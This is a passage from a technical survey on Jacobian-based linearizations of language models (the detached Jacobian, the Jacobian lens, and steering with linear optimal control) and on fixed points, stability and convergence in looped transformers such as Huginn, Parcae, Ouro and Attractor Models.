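Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets rid of the constant term by changing how the derivative is taken. Many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, have linear layers with no added constants. Their nonlinear steps can be written as a linear part multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. The procedure is:

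1. Run the model on a text and record the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear factor in each activation function.
2. Treat all of these as constants.
3. Differentiate the predicted output vector with respect to each input token's embedding, which gives one matrix per token.
4. Multiply each embedding by its matrix and add the results.

The sum matches the model's output vector with a relative error of about one millionth in 32-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings does not reproduce that vector.

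The detached slope reproduces an activation function's output exactly, but it can mispredict how that output changes with the input. Swish, for example, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), so an input of 2 gives 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. The detached slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the same output. The ordinary slope is 1.091, which would give 2.18. But if the input rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109. The ordinary slope predicts this change correctly, while the detached slope predicts 0.088.

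The detached Jacobian is therefore exact at the input where it is computed but wrong for nearby inputs, as Golden acknowledges. Unlike a Jacobian at a fixed point, the detached matrices cannot be used to test stability, and they must be recomputed for each new text. The procedure guarantees an exact match for any model of this form, so the match is not evidence that the model is nearly linear.

The matrices are more useful for describing how a particular text led to a particular prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions of its detached matrices decoded to words such as "most" and "one", and the leading input directions decoded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". But the matrices cannot explain why the model attended to those input words, because the attention weights are frozen.

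### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead averages ordinary Jacobians over many texts. The resulting *Jacobian lens* is meant to show which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens.
2. For each token and layer, compute how a small change in the residual stream there would affect the stream near the end of the model, at that token and at every later one.
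3. Average these Jacobians over tokens, later positions and passages to get one matrix per layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by its layer's matrix, apply the model's final normalization and output matrix, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

Replacing the average Jacobian with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, often showed the final answer at layers where the Jacobian lens showed an intermediate step.

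The lens drops the constant term, so we should not expect it to approximate the model's output. Through most of the network, it predicted the next token worse than the other two lenses did. But it recovered known intermediate concepts better than they did on all six sets of test prompts. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at one depth, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end.

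The lens also assigns every token a direction in the residual stream, which makes causal tests possible. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

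To test whether these directions have a special role, they derived vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each vector in two. Swapping the part that a few lens directions could reproduce worked in 61% of cases, even though that part held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they prevented it from changing the lens directions at later layers.

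Another experiment removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected. Performance on mathematics problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results.

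The lens also failed in several ways. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it has directions only for single-token concepts. In a broader test where the same swap had to work for many questions, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and number words were among the worst cases. Some computations do not depend on the lens directions. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named as a famous writer in a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. When the model had to break lines at a consistent width, the lens showed no character counts, although the model evidently used them.

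In an outside review, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with theories of consciousness, which does not affect the lens as a linearization. Another outside review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, concludes that the lens is finding something significant, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. It also considers whether swapping an intermediate such as France works only because its direction overlaps with that of the answer, Paris. Gurnee and colleagues' evidence against this explanation is that swapping intermediates took effect at earlier layers than swapping answers. The reviewer accepts that evidence, though in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

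### When an average Jacobian is informative

An average of Jacobians need not resemble any of them. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. The average Jacobian does preserve the average effect of a very small push. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a token's lens vector is exactly the direction in which such a push raises that token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. The effect in any one context may be quite different.

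Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as a linear approximation to the rest of the model and trace its readings mainly to a few concepts that the model expects to express soon. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that this derivation assumes Gaussian activations, whereas a few activations in real transformers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They derive a different account from the averaging itself. For a direction v of length 1, the lens matrix stretches v by

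a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

- a(v), the magnitude, is the average length of the response to a small push along v.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over later positions in the text.
- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts.

Suppose a push along one direction always produces a response of length 2, but the response points the opposite way in a quarter of contexts. The average response has length 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. A direction that produces the same response of length 1.2 in every context would rank higher, although its effect in each context is weaker.

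Singular values are related to Lyapunov exponents, which are defined over infinitely many steps. A transformer has finitely many layers, so Ostrow and colleagues use a finite-time version, which takes the logarithm of a singular value and divides it by the number of layers. For the two-layer product AB, the larger exponent is ½ log 4.49, or about 0.75 per layer.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model. A test of whether it predicts what the lens finds used small two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in how quickly they cycled, the order matched the prediction in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results were noisier when the variables differed in how much their effect depended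 on context. In four open language models, lens directions were more coherent than random ones, but these tests used only one dataset and one layer per model.

The theory also suggests that the lens will miss features that change from word to word, such as parts of speech, because they have low lag coherence. It may miss negation too, which probably has low context coherence. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the negation mechanism in their GRU by measuring how much the input Jacobian changed after "not", and averaging over contexts would blur that change. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that pick out faster-changing features by giving later positions oscillating weights.

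A direction with high context coherence is the closest here to an autonomous system, because the model processes it in nearly the same way whatever the text. But the lens maps one layer directly to the end of the model, so it cannot be applied repeatedly, as a Jacobian at a fixed point can.

### Linear models for steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding vectors to its residual stream as it runs. Later layers may amplify or shrink each addition, so the best one depends on their Jacobians. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, model this as

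δ(k+1) ≈ A_k δ(k) + u(k)

where δ(k) is the distance from a reference activation at layer k, A_k is the layer's Jacobian at that reference, and u(k) is the added vector. Their method works as follows.

1. Average the last token's activations over prompts with the desired property and over contrasting prompts. The difference gives a direction for the property at each layer.
2. Compute A_k at the average activation for the desired prompts.
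3. Work backwards from the last layer to find the feedback rule that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared additions. This is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering.
4. While the model runs, measure how far the activation falls short of a target along the property's direction, and scale the added vector accordingly.

This approach allows for a different Jacobian at every layer. The constant term is harder to handle, because passing one layer's average activation through the layer does not produce the next layer's average. The method's error bound includes this mismatch and a curvature term that grows with the square of δ. Sussillo and Barak compared the same two kinds of error, leftover drift and curvature, with the linear term at a slow point. The drift would be zero at a true fixed point. In the steered model, both errors pass through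 the later layers and fade only if those layers and the feedback together shrink them. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature from samples, so the bound is not guaranteed for other inputs.

To save computation, they calculate the Jacobians once and reuse them for every text. This works only if a layer's Jacobian changes little between texts. Among 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, around 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept. The similarity measure also compares only the Jacobians' output directions. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) would count as identical, although they depend on different input coordinates.

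The method greatly reduced the share of toxic continuations. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simpler feedback controller with the same target but without Jacobians. Comparing the two helps show how much the linear model contributes.

| Model | Unsteered | Simpler controller | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
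| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Most of the reduction came from feedback towards a good target, and the Jacobians removed much of what remained in the three smaller models. But steering also raised the perplexity of Gemma's text, as measured by another model, from 8.95 to 12.26. It raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score on a test of truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7, but lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 82.8% to 75.4%. The Jacobians barely helped Llama-3-8B on the truthfulness test, where it scored 63.6 with them and 63.0 with the simpler controller.

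## When looped transformers settle to a fixed point

A looped transformer runs its token vectors through the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token, so it applies the same map at every step along the depth axis. It also meets the other three conditions for fixed-point analysis. The state has a fixed size, with one vector for each prompt token. The prompt stays constant while the loop runs. Researchers can adjust the number of passes to run the loop long enough to see where the state ends up. These conditions hold only until the model generates a token, which lengthens the prompt and starts a new loop with a larger state.

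### Solving for the fixed point directly

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, already shared one set of weights across its layers. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that models of this kind tend to converge to a fixed point as the number of passes grows, and proposed computing that point directly. A deep equilibrium model takes a block f and an input x, and uses a root-finding algorithm to solve

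f(z*, x) − z* = 0

The solution z* replaces the last layer's output. Sussillo and Barak solved the same kind of equation to study a network after training, whereas a deep equilibrium model solves it for every prediction. As with minimizing q, the solver may find an unstable fixed point that repeated passes would never reach.

Ordinary training stores the intermediate results of every pass to compute how each weight affected the output. At a fixed point, this can be computed from the end state, so the memory needed for training doesn't grow with the number of passes. For example, if z* = az* + b, then z* = b/(1 − a), so with a = 0.5, z* changes by twice as much as b. For vectors, the factor 1/(1 − a) becomes (I − J)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian of one pass at z*.

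The method has drawbacks. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) points out that in general the fixed point need not exist or be unique. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that running a shared block a set number of times could be faster and more accurate at classifying images. Most looped language models also run a block a set number of times, so whether they settle has to be tested.

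### Why the loop needs the prompt at every pass

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the prompt into vectors e, a block of four layers updates the state x, and two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction. With 32 passes through the block, a token goes through 132 layers. The state starts as random noise. The block receives e at every pass, a method called *input injection*. Huginn joins x and e into one long vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix, with one half, A, acting on x and the other, B, acting on e.

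Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, explain the effect of injection with an equation from Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

R stands for everything nonlinear. We can drop it, treat the state as a single number h, and set the injected term Be to 1. If A is 0.5, this gives the earlier rule 0.5h + 1, which settles at 2. If A is 1, the state grows by 1 on every pass and never settles.

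For vectors, the fixed point is x* = (I − A)⁻¹Be, and each pass multiplies the state's difference from x* by A. The state therefore converges from every starting point exactly when the *spectral radius* ρ(A), the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of A, is below 1.

Injection also keeps the state dependent on the prompt. Suppose the prompt enters only as the starting state. If A is 0.5, the state decays to 0 for every prompt. If A is 1, the starting state persists, but so does every error. With injection, the effect of the starting state can die out while the final state still depends on the prompt.

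This argument leaves out R, whose slope adds to A. If A is 0.5 but R has a slope of 0.7 at the fixed point, the total is 1.2 and the state moves away. If A is 1 and R has a slope of −0.5, the total is 0.5 and the state settles. So ρ(A) is only a guide to what the whole block does. The equation also fails for models that normalize the state itself, such as Huginn and ByteDance's Ouro, because normalization divides the old state by a number that depends on the new one.

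Blayney and colleagues measured ρ(A) in four trained models that settle. Three of them, Llama (0.48), TinyLlama (0.45) and OLMo-2 (0.52), are ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. The fourth, Huginn, has a value of 0.24, though the equation does not apply to it. Training does not have to change ρ(A) much to produce a low value, because it starts at about 0.82 in a wide model under a common random initialization.

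A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues gives better evidence. They took a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, the looped model designed by Prairie and colleagues, and replaced A with a single number from 0.25 to 1. They trained each variant with at most 16 passes. At 0.25, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed steady well beyond 16 passes, whereas at 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse, as in the one-number example.

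### Isolated fixed points

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves more generally that when a loop receives the prompt only at the start, its fixed points are isolated for almost all weights. A continuous line of fixed points would need an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which is the same fine-tuning problem that line attractors have. The prompt can therefore only select from a predetermined set of end states. Selection is also hard to learn, because a small change to the starting state has almost no effect after many passes near a stable fixed point.

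With injection, each prompt defines its own map, and a stable fixed point moves smoothly as the prompt changes. In the one-number example, raising the injected term by 0.1 moves the fixed point by 0.2.

Labovich tested this with single-layer looped transformers on chess, sudoku and running sums of bits. On the hardest problems, the best model with injection beat the best one without it in every comparison. On running sums, models without injection that were trained on 32-bit strings scored 0% on 512-bit strings. Longer strings make the state larger, so the model has a different set of fixed points from the one it learned to select from in training.

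The theorem concerns exact fixed points after unlimited passes. A model that stops after four passes could still carry the prompt along a slow manifold. Isolated fixed points can also be enough if the task has few answers. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a loop without injection to add four-digit numbers. When they penalized instability, the loop's state settled and its accuracy stayed at 100% however many passes they ran.

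### Where to normalize

Injection does not guarantee a stable loop. Each layer of a *pre-norm* transformer normalizes only the copy of the state that it reads, then adds its output to the original state. A *post-norm* layer normalizes the sum instead. Most modern language models use pre-norm because it makes very deep stacks easier to train.

Pre-norm lets the state of a looped transformer grow. Yang and colleagues found that pre-norm versions of their addition model worked for the four passes used in training and a few more, then drifted until accuracy collapsed. The states of post-norm versions stayed bounded but settled at points that gave wrong answers. Adding layers before and after the loop made little difference to either problem.

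Labovich's models received the prompt at every pass, and normalizing the state helped them more. The best normalized model beat the best unnormalized one by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In the sudoku tests, the Jacobian at every converged state of the normalized models had a spectral radius below 1. When Labovich removed the normalization's contribution from those Jacobians, the spectral radius rose substantially, so normalization does more than prevent overflow.

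Stability also depends on how the injected prompt enters the residual stream. Suppose that mixing in the prompt scales the old state by g, and that the layer's update has slope h. If the mixture replaces the state before the update, one pass has slope (1 + h)g. If the layer only reads the mixture and adds its output to the old state, the slope is 1 + hg. With g = 0.5, the first design is stable for h between −3 and 1, and the second for h between −4 and 0. A layer that makes small updates has h near 0, which is well inside the first range but at the edge of the second. Labovich's pre-norm sudoku models with the second design never converged without normalization of the state.

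Geiping and colleagues had two failed training runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, every token's vector became the same. In the second, which used pre-norm, the loop's output stopped depending on the incoming state, and the model's predictions were as good after one pass as after 32. A loop whose output doesn't depend on its incoming state reaches its fixed point in one pass and is perfectly stable, so convergence alone does not explain what a model computes. For the successful run, they normalized both the copy of the state that each layer reads and the sum of the state and the layer's output, and cut the learning rate to a tenth.

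### Huginn's trajectories

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn only to predict the next token, with no reward for convergence. They drew the number of passes at random for each training step, with an average of about 32. They then ran the model for 128 passes and measured how far each token's state was from its final state. Many tokens' states converged, but those for the important words of a question did so more slowly.

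Other tokens did not settle to a fixed point. In a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state at "3" circled in all three of the planes they plotted. At the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state drifted steadily in one direction. They call this a "slider" and suggest, without testing it, that the model could use it to count passes. When they restarted the model from different random states, the same tokens converged, circled or drifted as before.

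Distance from the final state is an imperfect measure of convergence because it reaches zero at pass 128 even if the state is still moving. If the state drifts steadily, this distance falls in a straight line, whereas a state approaching a stable fixed point covers most of the distance early. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence either, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit.

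### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K test.

| Model | Passes in training | Prompt at every pass | Normalizes the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | Yes | Yes | Settles |
| Converted Llama | 32 | Yes | No | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | No | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | Yes | Drifts |

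In the three models that settle, the state still changes from layer to layer, but each layer produces the same vectors on every pass. In the earlier example, layer one moves x halfway to 1 and layer two moves it halfway to 3. When the pair is repeated, the state settles into alternating between 5/3 after layer one and 7/3 after layer two. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through them. Blayney and colleagues prove that this always happens when the whole block reaches a fixed point. The attention patterns then settle too, because each layer keeps receiving the same input.

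The change in Ouro's state from one pass to the next also shrank to a low level, but the state kept moving away. Ouro differs from the other models in several ways, so the comparison does not show why. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with different designs. Most were stable with injection, and none was stable without it. Models with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps were unstable even with injection, so normalizing the state after each pass is not enough to make a model stable. Some untrained 16-layer pre-norm models also oscillated despite injection.

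They also counted how often tokens fail to converge. In Huginn, about 0.02% of the tokens in the GSM8K test set circled, drifted or did something else. With the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues used when they found the orbits, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. In the converted Llama, the share of such tokens rounded to zero both with and without the prompt.

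The criterion for "converged" is loose. A token counted as converged if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state on 90% of passes, so a state that circles within about 18 degrees of its final direction would also count. The counts therefore show only that large orbits are rare, and Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

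### Tokens settle at different depths

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many passes each token in Huginn needs to converge. It counted a token as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per pass and stayed below that threshold. Tokens in the same text needed very different numbers of passes, and the number was almost unrelated to the token's position (rank correlation 0.14).

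Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, even though later tokens read from earlier ones. Earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so the Jacobian for the whole text is block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of each token's own block. In an example with two tokens, each represented by one number, the Jacobian might have rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.5). On each pass, the first token loses 10% of its error, while the second loses half of its own error but gains a tenth of the first token's. The second token cannot reach its exact fixed point before the first does, but it can get within 2% of it much sooner.

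The 2% criterion is a poor measure of how far a token still is from its fixed point. After a 2% step, the remaining error is 2% if the error halves on every pass, but nearly 200% if it shrinks by only 1% per pass.

A more practical test is to replace the keys and values from every pass with those from the last one. If the earlier tokens have settled, the current token should reach the same fixed point either way, and Huang and colleagues prove this when the current token's own update shrinks errors. They cite an experiment in which the replacement barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but ruined Ouro's. They also trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of passes, and the replacement cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%.

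The same design can have fixed points or lack them, depending on how it is trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with five passes and then ran them for 64 passes. Perplexity rose by more than 25% if training had traced errors back through all five passes, but by at most 2% if it had traced them back through only the last two.

### Models designed to settle

Three of the 2026 designs build stability in. Parcae limits A so that its spectral radius stays below 1. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that estimates the spectral radius of the whole block's Jacobian, including the nonlinear part. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) returns to deep equilibrium models. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output vector, and a smaller looped block refines it until the vector stops changing.

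Yang and colleagues' penalty multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian, rescales the result to length 1, multiplies again and squares the length. Many repetitions would give the spectral radius, but they use only one to save computation. For a non-normal matrix, this estimate can be too high, so the penalty also discourages temporary growth. For the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4), starting from (0, 1) gives 0.9 before squaring, although the spectral radius is 0.5.

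They fine-tuned Ouro with this penalty and a random number of passes. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning for stability | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The ordinary transformers tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters, scored between 48.8% and 67.8%. The stabilized model did better at four passes, but it had also trained on 400,000 extra mathematics problems. Its score still fell by 8.6 points between four passes and eight, so any fixed point it approaches gives worse answers than its state after four passes.

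Attractor Models also depend on injection. When the model added the proposal at every step, 99.7% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps, compared with 12.4% when the looped block received the proposal only as its starting state. To save computation, training replaces the factor (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which in the one-number example means using 1 instead of 2. In a small model, this approximation raised perplexity only from 33.91 to 34.05.

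Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared models with the same number of parameters and the same training text. These are their perplexities, where lower is better:

| Model | 140M | 370M | 770M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.48 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| Parcae | 19.06 | 14.49 | 12.49 |
| Attractor Model | 18.30 | 14.03 | 12.09 |

An ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and twice as much training text reached 11.95, slightly better than the largest Attractor Model, but it scored lower on a set of benchmarks (25.5 against 26.8). On very hard sudokus, with about 1,000 training examples, a 27-million-parameter Attractor Model solved 91.4% and an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. A 7-million-parameter Attractor Model solved 54.3%, compared with 74.7% for an earlier looped model of the same size.

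A looped model uses some of its parameters many times, so it does more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that spending extra computation on a larger ordinary model usually works better than spending it on more passes. They would compare Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter transformer. That comparison is too harsh, because only 1.5 billion of Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent size at about 32 billion parameters for training and 50 billion for use. But their own comparison of Huginn with a non-looped twin also leaves computation unequal. After training on the same amount of text, Huginn solved about 9% of GSM8K problems and the twin about 2%, but Huginn had used far more computation.

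Gao and colleagues' own looped model, Loopie, beat an ordinary transformer that took about the same time to train. Loopie runs each layer only twice before moving to the next, so its advantage cannot come from settling to a fixed point.

Extra passes also bring diminishing returns in models that do settle. In Parcae, the benefit of further passes fades exponentially, as it would if each pass removed a constant fraction of the remaining error. Attractor Models performed best after a single refinement step at every size, and nearly as well with none, because training had moved the first proposal close to the fixed point.

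## What a fixed point shows about how a looped transformer computes

Sussillo and Barak used fixed points to explain how their recurrent networks stored bits and switched between memories. Looped transformers can have fixed points too, and Yang and colleagues interpret reaching one as a sign that the model has finished reasoning. Even under that interpretation, a fixed point doesn't show how the model reached its answer or whether the answer is right.

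### Every pass repeats the same stages

In an ordinary transformer, early, middle and late layers do different jobs. Blayney and colleagues asked whether a looped model spreads these jobs over all its passes or repeats them on each pass. They took three measurements at every layer of every pass.

- **Mixing.** They computed the entropy of each token's attention weights and divided it by the largest entropy possible at that position. The score is 0 if a token attends to only one token and 1 if it attends equally to all the tokens it can see. A token that splits its attention equally between two of four tokens scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.
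- **Linear probes.** They trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors to answer multiple-choice questions.
- **Logit lens.** They checked how often the right answer scored highest when they applied the logit lens to each layer.

Within a pass, the probes generally did best in the middle layers and the logit lens improved towards the end, as in an ordinary transformer. The mixing scores over one pass of Ouro resembled those over a whole Llama model, and Parcae's resembled those of a version trained with a single pass. In the models converted from ordinary transformers, the loop repeated only the middle stages, because separate opening and closing layers handled the rest. Huginn's mixing scores did not match those of any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalization, which suppresses very large activations.

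Some of this repetition is automatic, because each layer does the same thing on every pass once the state has settled. Ouro is better evidence because its state never settles, yet its stages still repeated over the number of passes it was trained for, drifting only beyond that number. The stages also drifted in the small Parcae variant whose state kept growing, but not in the one whose state stayed bounded.

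These measurements describe the kind of work each layer does but do not identify an algorithm, since two loops could spread their attention equally widely while computing different things.

### Why a settled loop hides its algorithm

Suppose one loop adds up a list of numbers one at a time, while another finds the total on its first pass. Once each has the total, it leaves its state unchanged. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, point out that three common tests then give the same result for both loops:

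1. Skipping a pass has no effect, because that pass would have returned the state it received.
2. Successive passes have identical Jacobians, because each is the derivative of the same map at the same point.
3. Successive passes have identical features, because any method of extracting features receives the same state each time.

None of these results depends on what happened before the state settled. If the state has only nearly settled and the loop shrinks small errors, the differences between passes are also small.

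Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 64 small looped transformers. Half of them tracked whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even, and the other half added one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect at training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Even among models that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 10% to 95%. Skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong in any of the 50 models with enough correct answers to test. No measure of similarity between passes, including similarity of Jacobians, had an absolute rank correlation above 0.32 with accuracy on longer inputs.

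This objection doesn't apply to the sentiment classifiers. Each word moves their state to a new resting position that holds the score so far, so the Jacobians on the line attractor describe how each word updates the score. A looped transformer, however, receives the whole prompt at once and reaches its fixed point only at the end of the computation. Each prompt also has its own fixed point, so a list of fixed points would show the model's answers but not how it computes them.

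### Timing each answer

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured when each answer settles. Their tasks require an answer at every position, such as a running total. For position i in an input of length n, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first pass after which the decoded answer no longer changes. The way the longest convergence time grows with n suggests what kind of algorithm the model uses:

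- **Flat.** A shortcut takes the same number of passes at any length.
- **Logarithmic.** If the model combines items in pairs, doubling the length adds one round.
- **Linear.** If the model works through the items in order, doubling the length doubles the number of passes.

As a check, they revealed one new token per pass, which forces a model to work in order. Convergence time then grew by exactly one pass per token. The flat end of the scale is less well tested. The paper reports flat readings for its shortcut controls, but the models trained with a fixed number of passes had slopes of about 0.4 over the few lengths they could solve.

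The main experiments used the permutation problems described earlier, with the running result required at every position. In theory, a constant number of passes is enough for four items, and a number logarithmic in the input length is enough for five. The models that learned these tasks instead built up a prefix of correct answers, which grew by a fixed number of positions per pass. The ordinary transformers that He and colleagues trained on a similar problem seemed to combine permutations in groups, so sharing weights between layers may change which algorithm training finds.

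The speed of the solved prefix depended on how many passes the model had during training. These are the results for permutations of four items:

| Passes in training for n positions | Positions per pass needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, speed was proportional to the required speed raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, so the models learned to work about as fast as they had to. Zhang and colleagues did not search for faster solutions, so they do not claim that training avoids them. The rule has limits. Models that tracked whether a count was odd or even never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes they had. Models that composed permutations of five items, restricted to the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, reached only about 2.5 positions per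 pass when they needed 4.

With all 120 permutations of five items, models learned the task only if they were first trained on pairs. In theory this task is no harder than the one with 60 permutations, so the difficulty was probably in learning a larger table of products.

To test whether the solved prefix reflects the computation itself, they replaced the state at one position with a state from another input and let the loop continue. This never affected earlier positions, but it couldn't have, because each token attended only to itself and earlier tokens. The models needed that restriction to detect order, since they had no position encoding. The more informative result is that later positions already inside the solved prefix kept their correct answers, while those beyond it went wrong, and the boundary moved at the speed measured before.

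The solved prefix also predicted which models would handle longer inputs. In three groups of 16 models that differed only in their random seed, the share of a 32-position input that a model completed on schedule had rank correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58 with its accuracy at 64 and 128 positions. All these models had at most 25 million parameters and performed artificial tasks. Nobody has yet made the same measurement on a looped language model such as Huginn.

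### Does the end state depend on the start?

The same replacement experiment shows that finished answers can be stable in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues overwrote an answer inside the solved prefix, one model nearly always restored it within a pass, while three others almost never did. The prompt determines the resting state in the first model but allows many resting states in the other three, much as a flip-flop can rest at either value of its bit.

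In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a model *path independent* if its long-run behavior for a given input is the same from every starting state. The earlier rule 0.5h + 1 is path independent, but a rule that adds 1 at every step is not, because its result depends on the starting state and the number of steps.

Researchers measured path independence by running a model on two inputs, then rerunning each input from the other's end state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new end states. On mazes larger than those in training, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate. When the researchers searched for the worst starting states, the first network's accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to 0%.

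They also retrained 12 networks in ways that changed their path independence. Starting half the training examples from random noise made the networks more path independent and improved their accuracy on longer inputs. Penalizing path independence reduced their accuracy. A network did not need to reach a fixed point to benefit. One maze network ended up in different cycles when run with two different methods, and was over 99.9% accurate with both.

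Path independence doesn't guarantee a right answer, because a model that gives the same wrong answer from every starting state is also path independent. Anil and colleagues' hypothesis covers only models that have learned their training task. In Zhang and colleagues' three groups, the path-independence score had rank correlations of 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21 with accuracy on longer inputs. The negative correlation came from the group of the 60 even permutations of five items, where many models had failed to learn the task.

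### Settled answers can be wrong

Small looped networks that solve puzzles are useful for studying what a fixed point shows about computation because a computer can check every answer. The best-known example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025. It has about 7 million parameters and normally runs for 16 steps.

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM, one with attention and one without, for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. Between step 16 and step 512, the share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% without it. More than two-thirds of the failures at step 16 were therefore puzzles the model had not finished solving. The state typically made an unusually large jump at the step that solved the puzzle, then moved much less. On unsolved puzzles it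 kept moving. In the version with attention, 859 of the 875 solved puzzles stayed solved for the rest of the run, and the other 16 became unsolved for a time before being solved again.
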